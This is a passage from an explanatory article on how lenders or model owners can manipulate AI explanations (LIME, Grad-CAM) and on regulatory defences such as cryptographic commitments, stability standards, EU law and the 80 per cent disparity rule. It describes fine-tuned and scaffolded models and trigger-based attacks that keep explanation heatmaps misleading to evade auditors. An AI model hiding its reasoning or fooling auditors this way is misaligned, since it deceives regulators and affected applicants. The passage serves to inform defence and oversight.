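Le Merrer and Trédan suggest that cryptography could stop a remote lender from inventing explanations. The lender would first publish a commitment, a short code calculated from the model's weights. The code doesn't reveal the weights, but it would no longer match if the lender changed them. With each decision, the lender would supply a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the regulator check that a calculation is correct without seeing its secret inputs. The proof would show that the committed model made the decision and that the agreed method, applied to the same model, produced the explanation. ExpProof, a system from 2025, does this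 for versions of LIME.

Proving that a neural network produced a certain output takes far more computation than running the network, and LIME runs the network on many altered copies of the input for each explanation. Limiting this computation favors smaller models and fewer copies, but fewer copies make LIME's explanations less stable.

Such a proof would rule out a different stand-in for each applicant. It could also prevent the lender from choosing a convenient background sample or random seed, if the protocol fixes them in advance. But it wouldn't expose a manipulated model, because it only guarantees that the explanation was calculated correctly from the model the lender committed to. If the lender commits to a network that Heo and colleagues have fine-tuned, the heatmap really is the result of applying Grad-CAM to that network, so the proof is valid. The same is true of a scaffolded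 model, as long as the lender commits to all of it, including the detector and the harmless rule.

### Why one standard can't stop every attacker

A regulator might instead require explanations to be stable, so that similar inputs receive similar explanations. Noppel compares several such standards and finds that a standard that hinders one attacker may help another. The table applies these standards to two similar inputs, such as an image with and without a trigger.

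| Requirement for two similar inputs | Attack it hinders | Attack it leaves open or helps |
|---|---|---|
| Similar explanations if the predicted class is the same | Prediction-preserving | Dual |
| Similar explanations in every case | Prediction-preserving and dual | Explanation-preserving |
| Clearly different explanations if the predicted class differs | Explanation-preserving | Dual, if any different explanation will do |

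Suppose an attack changes a model's prediction from "dog" to "automobile" but keeps the explanation heatmap on the dog's head. A rule that explanations must never change much would help this attacker. A regulator could instead require the heatmap to change whenever the predicted class does, but that would help an attacker who only wants to confuse the analyst, because the new heatmap wouldn't have to be accurate.

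Checking that explanations are stable is an even weaker defence when the attacker changes the explanations of all inputs. A network manipulated so that its explanations always highlight the border of the photograph has perfectly stable explanations, and it would pass a stricter stability test than any unmanipulated network could.

Training methods that make explanations robust have the same gap. They can protect a model's explanations from the people who supply its inputs, but not from whoever trains it next. Noppel found that ordinary adversarial training was enough to make Grad-CAM explanations robust against altered inputs, but it did not stop Heo and colleagues' fine-tuning attack.

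### Legal duties and practice

European law requires explanations but specifies little about how to produce them. The General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. Lawyers long disagreed about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. In 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about a credit assessment that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The AI Act of 2024 adds a right to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision, and credit scoring systems count as high-risk. The Act originally set August 2026 as the starting date, but in 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems.

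Aïvodji and colleagues see a loophole in the data protection rules, which don't define a valid explanation. A lender that may choose the explanation method, the background data and the simple stand-in model can pick the combination that makes it look best. The word "actually" in the court's ruling narrows the loophole in principle, since a stand-in describes principles that the lender did not apply, but a regulator would still have to find out that the lender had used one.

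Misleading explanations have also appeared outside experiments. Facebook has offered a button users can click to see why they were shown an advertisement. Andreou and colleagues found these explanations incomplete and sometimes misleading, in a study cited by Le Merrer and Trédan. The study doesn't show that Facebook manipulated a model or meant to deceive anyone. But deception is hardest to prove in this situation, because each user sees one explanation at a time and can't inspect the system behind it.

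A regulator that mainly cares about unequal outcomes can avoid the problem by examining the decisions themselves. Le Merrer and Trédan describe a proposal based on a guideline from the American employment regulator, under which a system is suspect if one group's rate of favourable decisions is less than 80 per cent of another's. A lender that grants loans to 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women has a ratio of 67 per cent and would fail, regardless of its explanations. The ratio doesn't show why the rates differ, so the lender could still argue that the women had lower incomes, and the regulator would need a trustworthy explanation to assess that claim.
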